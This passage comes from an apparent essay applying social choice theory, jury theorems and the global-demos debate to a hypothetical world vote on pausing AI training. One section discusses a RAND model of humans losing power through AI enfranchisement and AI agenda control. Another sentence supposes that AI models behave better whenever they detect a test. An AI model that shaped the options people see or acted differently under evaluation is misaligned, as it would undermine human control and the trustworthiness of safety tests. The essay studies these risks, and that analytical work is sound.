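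The blocs' preferences do not meet this condition. Rankings with this pattern are not single-peaked on any arrangement of the options (Morreau 2014, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Each option in the table is some bloc's last choice, so none can go in the middle. But if C preferred licensed development to a pause, we could put licences in the middle. Licences would then beat a pause with the votes of B and C, and unrestricted development with the votes of A and B.

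Real electorates don't satisfy the condition exactly, since among thousands of people someone will hold almost any ranking. But it seems that a cycle can be avoided if most people come close. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties that did best in head-to-head contests. Some of the majorities among these parties were tiny, but a cycle would have required many more people to hold one particular ranking, which only about 5% of respondents held.

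The evidence better supports Riker's other point, that the choice of voting rule can change the result. This can happen even when majority preferences are perfectly coherent. The same Dutch data show a Condorcet winner, the centre-left party D66, which received 12% of the vote and came fourth. Vicente Fox won Mexico's presidential election of 2000 although, according to the survey, he would have lost to each of his main rivals head-to-head. Some pairs of rules disagree less often than others. Borda's method, for example, picked the Condorcet winner in about 93% of the elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied.

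People's preferences about AI may be less orderly than their preferences about parties. Voters have had years to learn where parties stand, and parties are fairly easy to place from left to right. A choice about AI involves safety, jobs and national advantage, and someone who agrees with her neighbour about one of these may disagree about the others. Bargaining over who gets the benefits is even more prone to cycles, because any way of dividing a fixed sum among three selfish blocs would lose a majority vote to another that gives two of them more. The election surveys provide no evidence about cycles of that sort. We shouldn't assume that a world vote on a pause would produce a cycle, but we can't be confident that it wouldn't.

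### Asking for more than a ranking

Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly people feel. If B is almost indifferent between licensed and unrestricted development but dreads a pause, its ranking is the same as if it cared equally about each step in the ranking. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that good social decisions need more information than rankings contain, such as how well off each option would leave people.

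Suppose each bloc gives every option a score from 0 to 10, and its scores fit its ranking:

| | Pause | Licensed | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Bloc B | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Bloc C | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 13 |

Licensed development wins, and there is no cycle. But this works only if a 7 from A means as much as a 7 from anyone else. Arrow doubted that it made sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. We can more plausibly compare large differences, such as one person losing their livelihood and another filling in a form, than tell one person's 7 from another's 6.

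Participants can also gain by misreporting their scores. If A claimed that licensed development was worth only 5 to it, a pause would win by 16 points to 15. B might foresee this and exaggerate too. Scores are probably more useful for an official who wants to know how a policy affects people than in a vote where participants know exactly how their answers will count.

Even when majority preferences form a cycle, what people want can still affect the choice. If every bloc ranked some further option last, such as a secret arms race, that option would lose every head-to-head vote. And if the order of voting was fixed in advance, the outcome would still depend on what the blocs wanted, just as it did when they voted on reasons. Collective control is possible without a uniquely correct popular will, but only if nobody is free to rearrange the agenda until she gets what she wants.

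### When AI systems join the decision

An AI system could also set the agenda. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory to measure how people might lose their say as AI systems take on more decision-making. They want to count decisive coalitions, which Arrow used to prove his theorem.

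They propose three metrics. These are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and the composition of the minimal ones. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux also describe three mechanisms by which people could lose power:

- *Human disenfranchisement*: fewer humans have a role in the decision.
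- *AI enfranchisement*: AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who makes up the decisive groups.
- *AI agenda control*: AI systems influence which options reach the humans who decide.

The process has a *terminal state*, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

In an invented example, not taken from their report, a five-member board licenses AI training and decides by simple majority. Any three members can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table compares this board with three others to show what the metrics can detect.

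| Board | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 all human |
| 3 humans, after the board abolishes two seats | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 all human |
| 3 humans and 2 AI systems | 3 of 5 | 10 | 1 all human, 6 with two humans and one AI, 3 with one human and two AIs |
| 5 humans and 2 AI systems in extra seats | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 all human, 20 with three humans and one AI, 10 with two humans and two AIs |

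Abolishing two human seats is disenfranchisement in Moon and Boudreaux's sense. It leaves fewer and smaller minimal coalitions, but they remain entirely human. Giving the two seats to AI systems instead leaves the number and size of the coalitions unchanged, but those figures don't reflect a large change in composition. Humans can now outvote the AI systems only if all three humans agree. This case combines disenfranchisement with AI enfranchisement, because humans lose the seats that the AI systems gain. Adding two AI systems to the original five humans is a purer case of enfranchisement. If AI systems held three of the original five seats, they could decide everything without any human vote.

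None of the boards in the table has reached the terminal state. But suppose the board leaves two seats empty and still requires three votes. The three remaining members must then all agree, so there is only one minimal coalition, and it is decisive for every choice. This board fits the literal description of the terminal state, although no AI system has any power and each human has a veto. A human dictator fits it too. The terminal state is therefore best understood as a warning about how concentrated power is, and we need to look at the composition to see whether humans hold that power.

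By Arrow's theorem, any procedure that satisfies his four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator, so its only minimal decisive coalition is one person. A majority board spreads power more widely but risks cycles. We should not treat every loss of consistency as a loss of control, since a single member might run a perfectly consistent board.

Agenda control is harder to see in these figures. If the board again has five human members, two with A's ranking, two with B's and one with C's, the majorities form the same cycle as before, and an AI system that only schedules the votes can choose the winner. There are still ten minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people may never learn of the options that an AI system has excluded. Moon and Boudreaux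 therefore want researchers to develop tests of when AI systems shape the options people are given, as well as of who is in the decisive coalitions.

Their approach would let us follow a trend across many decisions that each looked harmless. But it assumes we can identify the participants and know whose agreement is enough. That is easy for a board with written rules but much harder for an economy, or for a ministry where officials nearly always accept what an AI system recommends. An official who signs every recommendation counts as a human member of a coalition, even though she may decide nothing. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans overrule AI systems and how much time they have to decide, which would help reveal such cases. He adds that RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

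Counting coalitions doesn't show how likely their members are to agree, how important the decisions are, or whose interests an AI member serves. If two AI systems on the board vote exactly as their human users instruct, it may be more accurate to count the two absent users than the two AIs.

The number of parties that must agree can also depend on the option. At present, any government or company with enough computers can continue AI training alone, but a pause requires all of them to agree, regardless of what most people in the world want.

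## When many people together judge well

Suppose the three blocs all want to benefit from AI without a catastrophe, and their voting procedure never produces contradictory results. They could still vote against a pause because they wrongly believed that training was safe. The policy they chose would then fail to produce the outcome they wanted. Collective control therefore requires competence as well as coherence, since a public that can't tell which option serves its goals will achieve them only by luck.

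There is an old argument that a large public can judge better than almost any of its members, which is a reason to doubt that experts should decide.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published the argument in 1785, along with his paradox. He considered a jury that must choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror has the same probability *p* of voting for the correct verdict, and the jurors' errors are independent, so that learning that one juror was wrong tells us nothing about the others. If the number of jurors, *n*, is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

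P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*, and the rest is the probability that exactly those *k* are right. The theorem is that if *p* is more than ½ but less than 1, P rises as the jury grows and approaches 1.

If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75.3% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is 97.9%. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. List's *Collective Wisdom* compares the voters to tosses of a coin that slightly favours heads. Ten tosses may well produce more tails than heads, but a million almost certainly won't.

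The same arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable when their members do worse than chance. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 24.7% of the time, and in a group of 101 only 2.1%.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a country of millions of slightly competent voters would hardly ever make a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) suggests treating such a conclusion as an argument against the premises. The four premises are that a correct answer exists, voters do better than chance, they vote sincerely, and their errors are independent. Whether the pause has a correct answer takes longer to discuss, so it comes last.

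### Beating chance and voting sincerely

Being right more often than not is harder than it looks. People who are good at judging whether the world will warm may be bad at judging whether it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. The evidence usually fits nearby figures just as well, so most of them would reject the exact figure even if it were true.

Large votes can also go wrong on a claim that combines several others. The blocs all assume that a pause is right only if continuing is dangerous and a pause can be verified. Suppose both are true, and each voter judges each of them correctly 65% of the time, independently. Each voter then accepts both only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so a large direct vote would almost certainly reject a pause that the world needed. Separate votes on danger and verification would almost certainly get both right, which favours premise-based voting if people answer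 honestly.

Voters also differ in competence. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, and two people who are each right 60% of the time join her. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. If a hundred such people join her, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Adding weaker judges can therefore make a group less accurate before it makes it more accurate. The loss may be permanent if the newcomers are weak enough, or if people in a large electorate stop informing themselves because one vote hardly matters.

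People may vote against their own judgment even when everyone wants the right answer. Suppose one of nine jurors thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, but in that case four competent colleagues believe he is innocent, so his guilt is less certain than she thought. She may therefore vote to acquit. If every juror reasoned this way, the jury would acquit a defendant whom all nine believed guilty.

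In a world vote, a single voter has little reason to vote strategically, because the chance of casting the deciding vote is tiny. Strategic voting by whole blocs, such as B and C, is a bigger worry.

### Shared evidence

The independence condition is the least realistic. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but their errors still won't be independent if the same report or rumour misled them all. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine wind blowing an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Each juror can weigh the evidence carefully and still convict, and a larger jury would do no better.

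In Dietrich and List's model, an ideal observer interprets the evidence as well as anyone could without knowing the truth. Each juror agrees with the ideal observer's interpretation more than half the time, and the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, but the probability that its majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

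Suppose everyone judges the danger of AI from the same published safety tests, which give the wrong answer one time in ten. If each voter interprets the tests correctly 60% of the time, a single voter is right 58% of the time and a majority of 101 voters is right 88% of the time. A majority of the whole world is right 90% of the time, as often as the tests are, so it would need better tests to be right more often.

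New evidence can raise this limit. If a hundred laboratories each run their own test, they add new information rather than more interpretations of the same information. But their tests may share a hidden fault. For example, if AI models behaved better whenever they detected a test, all hundred laboratories might be wrongly reassured.

Condorcet's theorem requires voters' errors to be independent and voters to be competent, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, making one of these conditions plausible tends to make the other implausible. If we consider only situations in which all the common influences on voters are the same, the voters' remaining errors could well be independent. But some of those situations will mislead most people into the wrong answer, and then the competence condition fails.

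Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann repaired the theorem in 2013 by weakening the competence condition. Voters may be worse than chance in some situations, but they must have a *tendency to competence*, which means that a voter's accuracy is at least as likely to be above 50% by any given amount as to be below 50% by the same amount. For example, it must be 70% at least as often as it is 30%. They keep the assumptions that, in any given situation, all voters are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability approaches 100% only if voters are better than chance in every situation. In general, it approaches the probability that voters are better than chance, plus half the probability that they are exactly at chance.

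Suppose that voters' accuracy is 70% in six situations out of ten, 50% in two and 30% in the other two. One voter is right 58% of the time. A huge electorate is right about 70% of the time, because its majority is almost always right in the first six situations, right half the time in the next two and almost always wrong in the last two. This is a much more believable advantage than Condorcet's. Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, also defend jury theorems by reinterpreting independence and competence. But nobody has measured how often the situation would favour the truth in a world vote on AI, so we can't use the theorem to judge how far to trust the result.

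### What correlation costs

We can estimate how much information correlated voters provide. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between any two scores. The variance of the average score, which measures how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For *m* independent voters it would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

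m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

so *n* correlated voters are worth about *m* independent ones. As *n* grows, *m* never exceeds 1/r. If *r* is 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates, and so are eight billion. The 101 voters who were right 97.9% of the time when independent are now worth only about nine, and their majority is right roughly 73% of the time.

This is only an approximation, because it matches the variance of the average vote and not the probability that the majority is right. In the following two worlds, voters have the same average accuracy, 60%, and the same correlation, 0.015:

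- In one world, every voter's accuracy is 54% on half of all questions and 66% on the rest. Most voters are always more likely to be right than wrong, so a large enough majority is almost always right.
- In the other, everyone's accuracy is 62% on nine questions out of ten and 42% on the tenth. A very large majority is right on the nine and wrong on the tenth, so it is right about 90% of the time.

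The formula gives both worlds the same limit, equivalent to about 67 independent voters, who together would be right about 95% of the time. That accuracy is too low for one world and too high for the other. A large electorate's accuracy depends on how often something misleads most people at once, which can't be determined from a single correlation.

### When everyone asks an AI

If people consult AI systems before they vote, those systems become a new common influence. Using several companies' systems might not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched 33% of the time. In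 a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

This study suggests that a citizen who checks one chatbot's answer against another's gets less confirmation than she may think. It doesn't show that models share more errors than people do, because it tested only models, and people also fall for tempting wrong answers.

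*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which also tested only models, shows how correlated errors can make a vote less accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but their majority was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Unequal ability probably explains part of the result, as it did when two weaker judges joined the expert. Correlated errors don't always make voting useless. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), researchers used three classifiers to identify who was speaking in recordings of city council meetings. All three relied on the same underlying model but received different inputs, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any one of them.

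Experiments on human users have had mixed results. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. The participants were writing fiction, so we can't infer that their judgments about facts would also have converged.

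A forecasting experiment is closer to voting. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about future events. Some could consult an assistant built on a leading model of the time, while a control group had a weaker one that made no predictions. The better assistants improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the forecasts became so alike that the crowd's combined forecast suffered. This is good evidence that AI can help people judge, although the experiment used only six questions and the participants were not voting on a decision.

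Advice can make each person more accurate but a large group less accurate. Suppose people are each right 60% of the time, independently, and then all get the same AI adviser, which is right 90% of the time. Each person follows it half the time and otherwise relies on her own judgment.

| | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 75% |
| Majority of 11 | 75% | 90% |
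| Majority of 101 | 98% | 90% |

When the adviser is wrong, only 30% of the voters are likely to be right, so in a large group the majority will be wrong too. The small group gains from the adviser because it had too few members to correct its own errors. But real voters were not independent even before AI. If shared newspapers and rumours already limited the large group to being right 80% of the time, an adviser who was right 90% of the time might improve it too. The effect of AI on an electorate therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and on what voters would otherwise rely on.

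### Diversity and ability

Some democratic theorists hope that a varied public can solve problems that defeat experts. Lu Hong and Scott Page modeled this in 2004. In their model, each person looks for the best solution by her own method until she can't improve on what she has found, and then someone else continues from there. They assume that nobody ever replaces a solution with a worse one, that nobody always finds the best one alone, and that wherever the search gets stuck, someone in the population can find an improvement. They proved that, given a large enough pool of people, a large enough random group almost certainly does better than an equally large group of the best individuals. The best individuals in a huge pool all search in the same way, so they get stuck in the same places.

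In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore uses this result to defend democracy. We can't know in advance whose point of view a political problem will require, so in her view the safest policy is to include everyone.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is nearly trivial. Its group of experts amounts to many copies of one person who sometimes fails, while its assumptions guarantee that a large random group contains somebody who can take the next step. She also found a counterexample to the theorem as first stated, though an extra assumption repairs the theorem. Thompson seems right that the theorem provides little evidence about real groups, because it assumes that someone in the group can take the next step, which is what we want to find out.

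Another of Page's results is simple algebra and holds for any group that averages its members' estimates:

(group's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − average of (distances from the group's estimate)².

Suppose three people estimate that inspectors need 2, 6 and 10 weeks to find a hidden data centre, when the truth is 8. The group's estimate is the average, 6, so its squared error is 4. This equals the average of the individuals' squared errors (14⅔) minus the average of their squared distances from the group's estimate (10⅔). So for a given level of individual error, more varied estimates make the group more accurate. But adding someone who guesses 500 would make the group less accurate, because it would increase the average individual error more than the variety.

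Jason Brennan's criticism in *Against Democracy* (2016) is more about voters than about the mathematics. The people in Hong and Page's model agree on what counts as a better solution and recognise one when they see it. Brennan thinks actual voters often do neither, and that many of their errors are in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. He argues that even if diversity is valuable, that may only support choosing a varied group of well-informed people rather than including everyone.

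This is a strong objection to the claim that including everyone always produces better decisions, but a weaker argument for excluding anyone. David Estlund replies to such proposals that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could reasonably object to being ruled by the rest. If bloc A's experts chose the panel, they might leave out the one engineer in C who knew how to hide a training run. Even a panel that decided well for everyone would not give the public control unless the public could tell when to replace it. Knowing when to replace the panel also takes some competence, though perhaps less than judging whether an AI model is safe.

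### What the blocs could be right about

Of the blocs' questions, the one about verification best fits a jury theorem, because whether inspectors would catch a laboratory that went on training doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The blocs could produce new evidence by asking volunteers to hide training runs and counting how many the inspectors found. A laboratory with billions at stake might hide its work better than a volunteer, but people can investigate that too.

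Whether continuing is "seriously dangerous" is partly a factual question. The probability of a catastrophe may be very hard to estimate, because nobody has a record of comparable cases and everyone relies on much the same evidence, but some estimates are better supported than others. How high the probability must be to count as serious is a question about values. A and C could agree that the probability is 1% and still disagree about whether that is tolerable.

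Whether the world *should* pause depends even more on values, and some philosophers doubt that such questions have correct answers. Jury theorems can apply even without objective moral truths, because they only require a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. For example, if the blocs had signed a treaty promising to pause whenever the risk exceeded 1% and inspectors could verify it, there would be a correct answer about what the treaty required. Without such a standard, C may oppose a pause because it wants to catch up. It would be odd to call that a misjudgment, and making the voters more competent would not remove the disagreement.

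A large electorate can choose what is best for most of its members even if each person votes only on whether a pause would be good for her. Suppose a pause would be good for 70% of people, and each person has a 60% chance of judging her own interests correctly. The expected vote for a pause is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, so if errors are independent, a majority of a large electorate will almost certainly vote for it. That choice may still be wrong if the minority has much more to lose. What is best for most voters may also not be best for most of the people affected, who include children and people not yet born.

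## Who would count as the people deciding about AI

In all the votes on the pause so far, the voters were assumed to be the inhabitants of A, B and C. Someone has to decide who votes before the voting starts, and that decision can change the result. Suppose the choice is between a pause and licensed development, and the leading laboratories are all in B. A and C prefer a pause, while B prefers licensed development. A pause wins if everyone votes, but licensed development wins if the vote is limited to the people of B because the laboratories are theirs.

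The blocs could hold an earlier vote on who may vote. If all three take part, A and C will presumably include themselves. If only B takes part, it may well keep them out. Either way, the earlier vote confirms the electorate it started with. The blocs could also vote on who takes part in the earlier vote, but that vote would need voters too, and so on without end. A democratic vote cannot decide who may vote without already having voters, which is known as the *boundary problem*. The political theorist Frederick Whelan gave the classic account of it in 1983. Macdonald's *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* quotes his description of the task as "defining or bounding" the membership of the citizenry.

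Few countries have had to decide from scratch who their people are. Most got their borders through wars, royal marriages or colonial officials, and the people inside argued afterwards about who could vote. Humanity has not inherited an electorate, so anyone who wants it to decide about AI needs a principle for whom to include that doesn't itself depend on a vote.

### Those whom the decision affects

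The *all-affected principle* gives a say in a decision to everyone it affects and no one else. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) traces the principle's political use to the thirteenth century, when Edward I of England summoned bishops and abbots to parliament with the maxim that what touches all should be approved by all.

Taken literally, the principle is hard to apply, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which in turn depends on who votes. A pause in AI training would affect a patient who would otherwise have got a new drug sooner, while continued training might affect a translator who loses her job. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that we should therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since voters could put almost anything on the agenda, this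 would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

That seems absurd for a village deciding where to put its car park. It is much less odd for the pause, because the patient and the translator have something at stake whichever option wins, and they could live anywhere. Valentini points out in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* that even a decision to leave things as they are affects those who would have fared differently under the alternative.

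Valentini narrows the principle in two ways. It applies only to important interests, so a pedestrian gets no vote on a street closure that makes her walk slightly longer. It also applies only to decisions suitable for a vote so, in an example from Robert Nozick, a woman has no say in whether the man she loves marries someone else, however much she minds. Neither restriction would exclude many people from a decision about the pause.

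Another difficulty is that people may have unequal amounts at stake. Thomas Christiano argues that equal votes are fair only among people who have roughly equal stakes over time, which he thinks is true of fellow citizens but not of the whole world. Valentini answers, following Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, that people should have a say in proportion to their stakes. Bangladeshis would then have more say over climate policy than the British. She thinks people can reasonably agree on at least some comparisons of stakes.

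Agreement would be harder on AI. If the main danger is that AI kills everyone, all three blocs have about the same at stake, and the pause beats licences by two to one. If the main issue is the money that B would make from licences, B might claim to have three times as much at stake as either of the others, and licences would win by three to two. To weight the votes, the blocs would first have to agree on how dangerous AI is, which is one of the questions that divide them.

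### Those whom the law coerces

The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to those who are subject to a decision. In its narrowest form, it includes only the people whom a law legally binds. Arash Abizadeh objects that a state could coerce refugees while refusing to recognise them as its legal subjects, so he thinks the principle should include the people whom the law in fact coerces. Since border guards restrict the freedom of everyone outside a state as well as inside it, he concludes that foreigners are entitled to a say in how the state controls its borders.

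David Miller replies that a border prevents people from doing one thing and leaves them free to do others, which is not coercion. Valentini doubts that prevention and coercion are clearly distinct, because border guards who prevented someone from doing everything except one thing would be forcing her to do it.

A treaty that forbade anyone to train the most capable models would threaten everyone on earth with punishment, including billions of people who could never afford the computers, so the principle seems to give everyone a vote on the treaty. But if B allows its laboratories to continue, it does not coerce the translator in A who loses her job, or a family in C who die in an accident caused by an AI system. It would be strange if the whole world could vote on forbidding dangerous training but only B could vote on permitting it. Valentini similarly objects that a nuclear power station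 just across a border may matter far more to the neighbours than a seat-belt law, although only the law coerces them.

A defender of the all-subjected principle could say that permission also relies on coercion. B's police keep trespassers out of the data centres, and Eric Cavallero argues that the international rules of property coerce people all over the world. But if this coercion is enough to give foreigners a vote on B's laboratories, it also gives them a vote on B's farms and factories. The principle would then include almost as many people as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle.

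### Existing peoples

Miller and Sarah Song, among others, would leave democracy to existing peoples and their states. They think it works only among people who trust one another and share some principles and interests, and that the world as a whole currently lacks these bonds. Will Kymlicka adds that people belong to a "community of fate" if they care about each other's fate and want to share it, and that exposure to the same forces is not enough. Goodin replies that whom we feel attached to is morally arbitrary, and that a common history matters only because it ties people's interests together.

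On this view, each people would decide about its own laboratories. B would adopt licences, and the inhabitants of A and C could only ask their governments to protest or bargain. Miller and Song would give outsiders some protection, since they support international rules that limit what states may do, though these rules would not be made democratically. Such rules might forbid B to train a model likely to kill foreigners. But somebody would have to decide what risk was acceptable, and A and C would have no vote on that.

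List and Koenig-Archibugi describe two ways to reduce the mismatch between the people a decision affects and the people who feel they belong together. Governments can encourage a wider sense of identity, or they can try to keep the effects of their decisions within their own borders. AI makes the effects especially hard to contain, because anyone who has a model's files can copy them to another country, and a firm in one country may have to respond to competitors in another even if no files are copied.

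### Future people and AI systems

People who are not yet born could have more at stake in the pause than anyone alive, particularly if continued training might cause extinction. The all-affected principle therefore seems to include them, but they can't vote, and the living would have to choose anyone who voted for them. It is also unclear which future people to include, since the decision may affect who is born. The all-subjected principle gives them a claim only when a law coerces them. By then they could repeal a pause, but if there had been no pause, they might be unable to undo the effects. Those who would leave the decision to existing peoples can at least say that nations last for generations and that citizens often care about their grandchildren, although this doesn't give future people a say.

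An AI system has a claim under the all-affected principle only if it has interests of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system does. Abizadeh's principle rests on respect for people's autonomy, so it would include an AI system only if the system had the kind of autonomy that deserves respect. A nation might one day accept AI systems as fellow citizens, though Miller's view doesn't require it to. If AI systems could vote, a company could win an election by running a billion more copies of a system that agreed with it. To prevent this, people would have to limit the number of copies or make copies of the same system share a vote, and settle these rules before any AI system could vote on them.

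### A population that could act together

List and Koenig-Archibugi think that writers on the global demos have focused too much on who its members are and too little on what it must be able to do. They are willing to treat all of humanity as a candidate for a demos on global issues, because those issues affect everyone. But even if we knew exactly who should belong, the members might disagree so deeply that they could not govern themselves. They therefore define a demos as a collection of people who meet the right membership criterion and could, in principle, be organised democratically to function as a state-like group agent.

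A population can meet this definition without having a state, as long as it would have a working one in some feasible circumstances. Humanity could therefore be a demos even though it has no government. List and Koenig-Archibugi think that the people of Iraq didn't meet the definition for a time after the American invasion of 2003 because of their internal conflicts. They also think that Europe's population is closer to meeting it now than it was a hundred years ago.

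They suggest two practical requirements. *External coherence* means that we can attribute consistent preferences to the population by a democratic standard such as majority rule. *Internal cohesion* means that its members are united enough to accept collective decisions and carry them out. Members can want different policies, but they should largely agree on what the disagreement is about. For example, everyone might see AI policy as a choice between more and less caution but differ over how much is right.

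The blocs fail the test of coherence because the majority preferences among a pause, licences and unrestricted development form a cycle. If B's population grew to just over half of the world's, the cycle would disappear, because every majority would agree with B. But A and C would be as unhappy as before, and no more willing to cooperate. List and Koenig-Archibugi use a similar example about climate policy to show why coherence is not enough.

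List and Koenig-Archibugi propose a rough measure of cohesion: the size of the largest group whose preferences are single-peaked, as a share of the whole population. Any two of the blocs form such a group, so the world scores two thirds, the lowest possible score with three options. At least one option must be the last choice of no more than a third of the people, and if we put that option in the middle, everyone who doesn't rank it last has single-peaked preferences. They offer the measure only as a simple diagnostic test, and this two-thirds minimum is a reason not to read much into a single score.

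Their test also can't replace a principle for deciding who counts as a member. Excluding any one of the blocs would make the world coherent, but that would be a terrible reason to exclude it.

To see whether humanity could become more of a demos, List and Koenig-Archibugi examine the creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. In the 1990s, some governments wanted a strong, independent court, some wanted one under the control of the UN Security Council, and others wanted a weak court or none. Judging by their arguments, an early vote might have produced a cycle like the blocs'. But in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The chair had put together a package with some concessions, and campaigners had spent years arguing with officials and giving legal advice to small delegations. List and Koenig-Archibugi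 think the strong court won mainly because many governments came to support it, and that discussion helped persuade them.

They conclude that a global demos is not completely out of reach, at least on certain issues. That caution is appropriate, since they had to use governments' positions as a substitute for what the world's people thought. The comparison with AI is also not very encouraging, because the United States and China voted against the court and have never joined it. A court can still try cases without them, but a pause in AI training that left out both countries would achieve very little.

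### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Critics of global democracy often say that it is impossible or pointless without a global demos. Valentini distinguishes four things they might mean. She thinks an ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, nobody has shown it to be infeasible, and people could reach it without doing too much harm on the way.

Critics of global democracy might mean that it is undesirable because no decision applies to everyone. Valentini answers that border controls and property rules coerce people everywhere, and that trade and climate policy affect them everywhere. A decision about the most capable AI models would be at least as good an example of one that applies to everyone.

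They might instead mean that global democracy is infeasible now, because people in different countries do not trust one another enough. Valentini agrees. She imagines a democratic world body voting to hold polluters responsible for the harm from climate change, which would require the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Such a vote is almost unthinkable today, and the United States would probably ignore it. But an ideal that people cannot achieve now may still be worth pursuing. When slavery was a dominant practice, hardly anyone could have shown how to abolish it, but giving up for that reason would have been a mistake.

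A stronger claim is that human nature rules out a global demos permanently. Some critics say that solidarity cannot extend so far, others that people will never agree on enough, and others that no voter could keep up with the politics of the whole world. Valentini replies that most democracies are already too large for citizens to feel much solidarity with all the others, and that India and Canada sustain democracy with very diverse populations. Parties and campaign groups could do some of the research for voters. She also notes that members of the European Parliament tend to vote with their party rather than their country.

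Finally, forming a global demos might require too much harm. Perhaps people become a demos only by fighting a tyrant together, in which case the world would first need a global tyrant. Valentini sees no reason to think this is the only way. Fear of nuclear war might bring peoples together, for instance, or they might gradually make existing international bodies more democratic.

Her replies succeed against anyone who wants to abandon the ideal altogether, partly because she puts the burden on critics to prove that it is infeasible. For a decision about AI, the claim she accepts may be the most important one. If people have to choose within a few years whether to pause, it does not help them much that a global demos might exist in a century. Many theorists have in any case adopted more modest goals. *Post Post-Cold War Democratic Theory* (Culp and Sawyer 2024) describes a shift from designing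 a global democracy towards asking how existing international bodies could become somewhat more democratic.

### What the people would have power over

A worldwide vote for a pause would change nothing if no institution could enforce it. Macdonald therefore argues that a democratic unit has two boundaries, one determining who belongs to the demos and the other determining the scope of its *public power*, meaning what its institutions can do. She compares the demos to a mind and public power to a body, which both enables and limits a person's actions.

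A demos cannot create an institution simply by voting for one. Its members would need to know what institutions would work and how to create them, which Macdonald calls the *competency condition*. They might meet this condition for a small, simple problem, but she thinks they could not for a complex global one. In her view, people more often take over institutions that somebody else built for another purpose. In an example she borrows from the philosopher John Dewey, twelfth-century English kings extended their own courts to gain money and prestige, and the courts later came to serve the public.

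Macdonald therefore recommends starting with the institutions that already have power, including companies and international organisations, and bringing each under the control of the people it affects. A person would belong to many overlapping demoi, and might have a say in one AI company as a user and in another as a neighbour of its data centre. She admits that elections would often be impractical in such shifting groups, and that it could become unclear whom to hold responsible for what.

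This approach has an advantage for AI, because a few companies and their chip suppliers already hold the power to train the most capable models. It could work well for decisions each company can make alone, such as how its chatbot treats children. It is less suitable for a pause, because each company's demos might vote to continue for fear of losing business to the others, even if nearly everyone in all of them would prefer a joint pause.

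### The United Nations and assemblies chosen by lot

The UN has two bodies specifically for AI, both created by its General Assembly in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General chose the 40 members of one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from more than 2,600 applicants. The members come from all the UN's regions, with no more than two of any nationality, but they do not represent their countries. They assess the evidence on non-military AI and cannot set or enforce rules.

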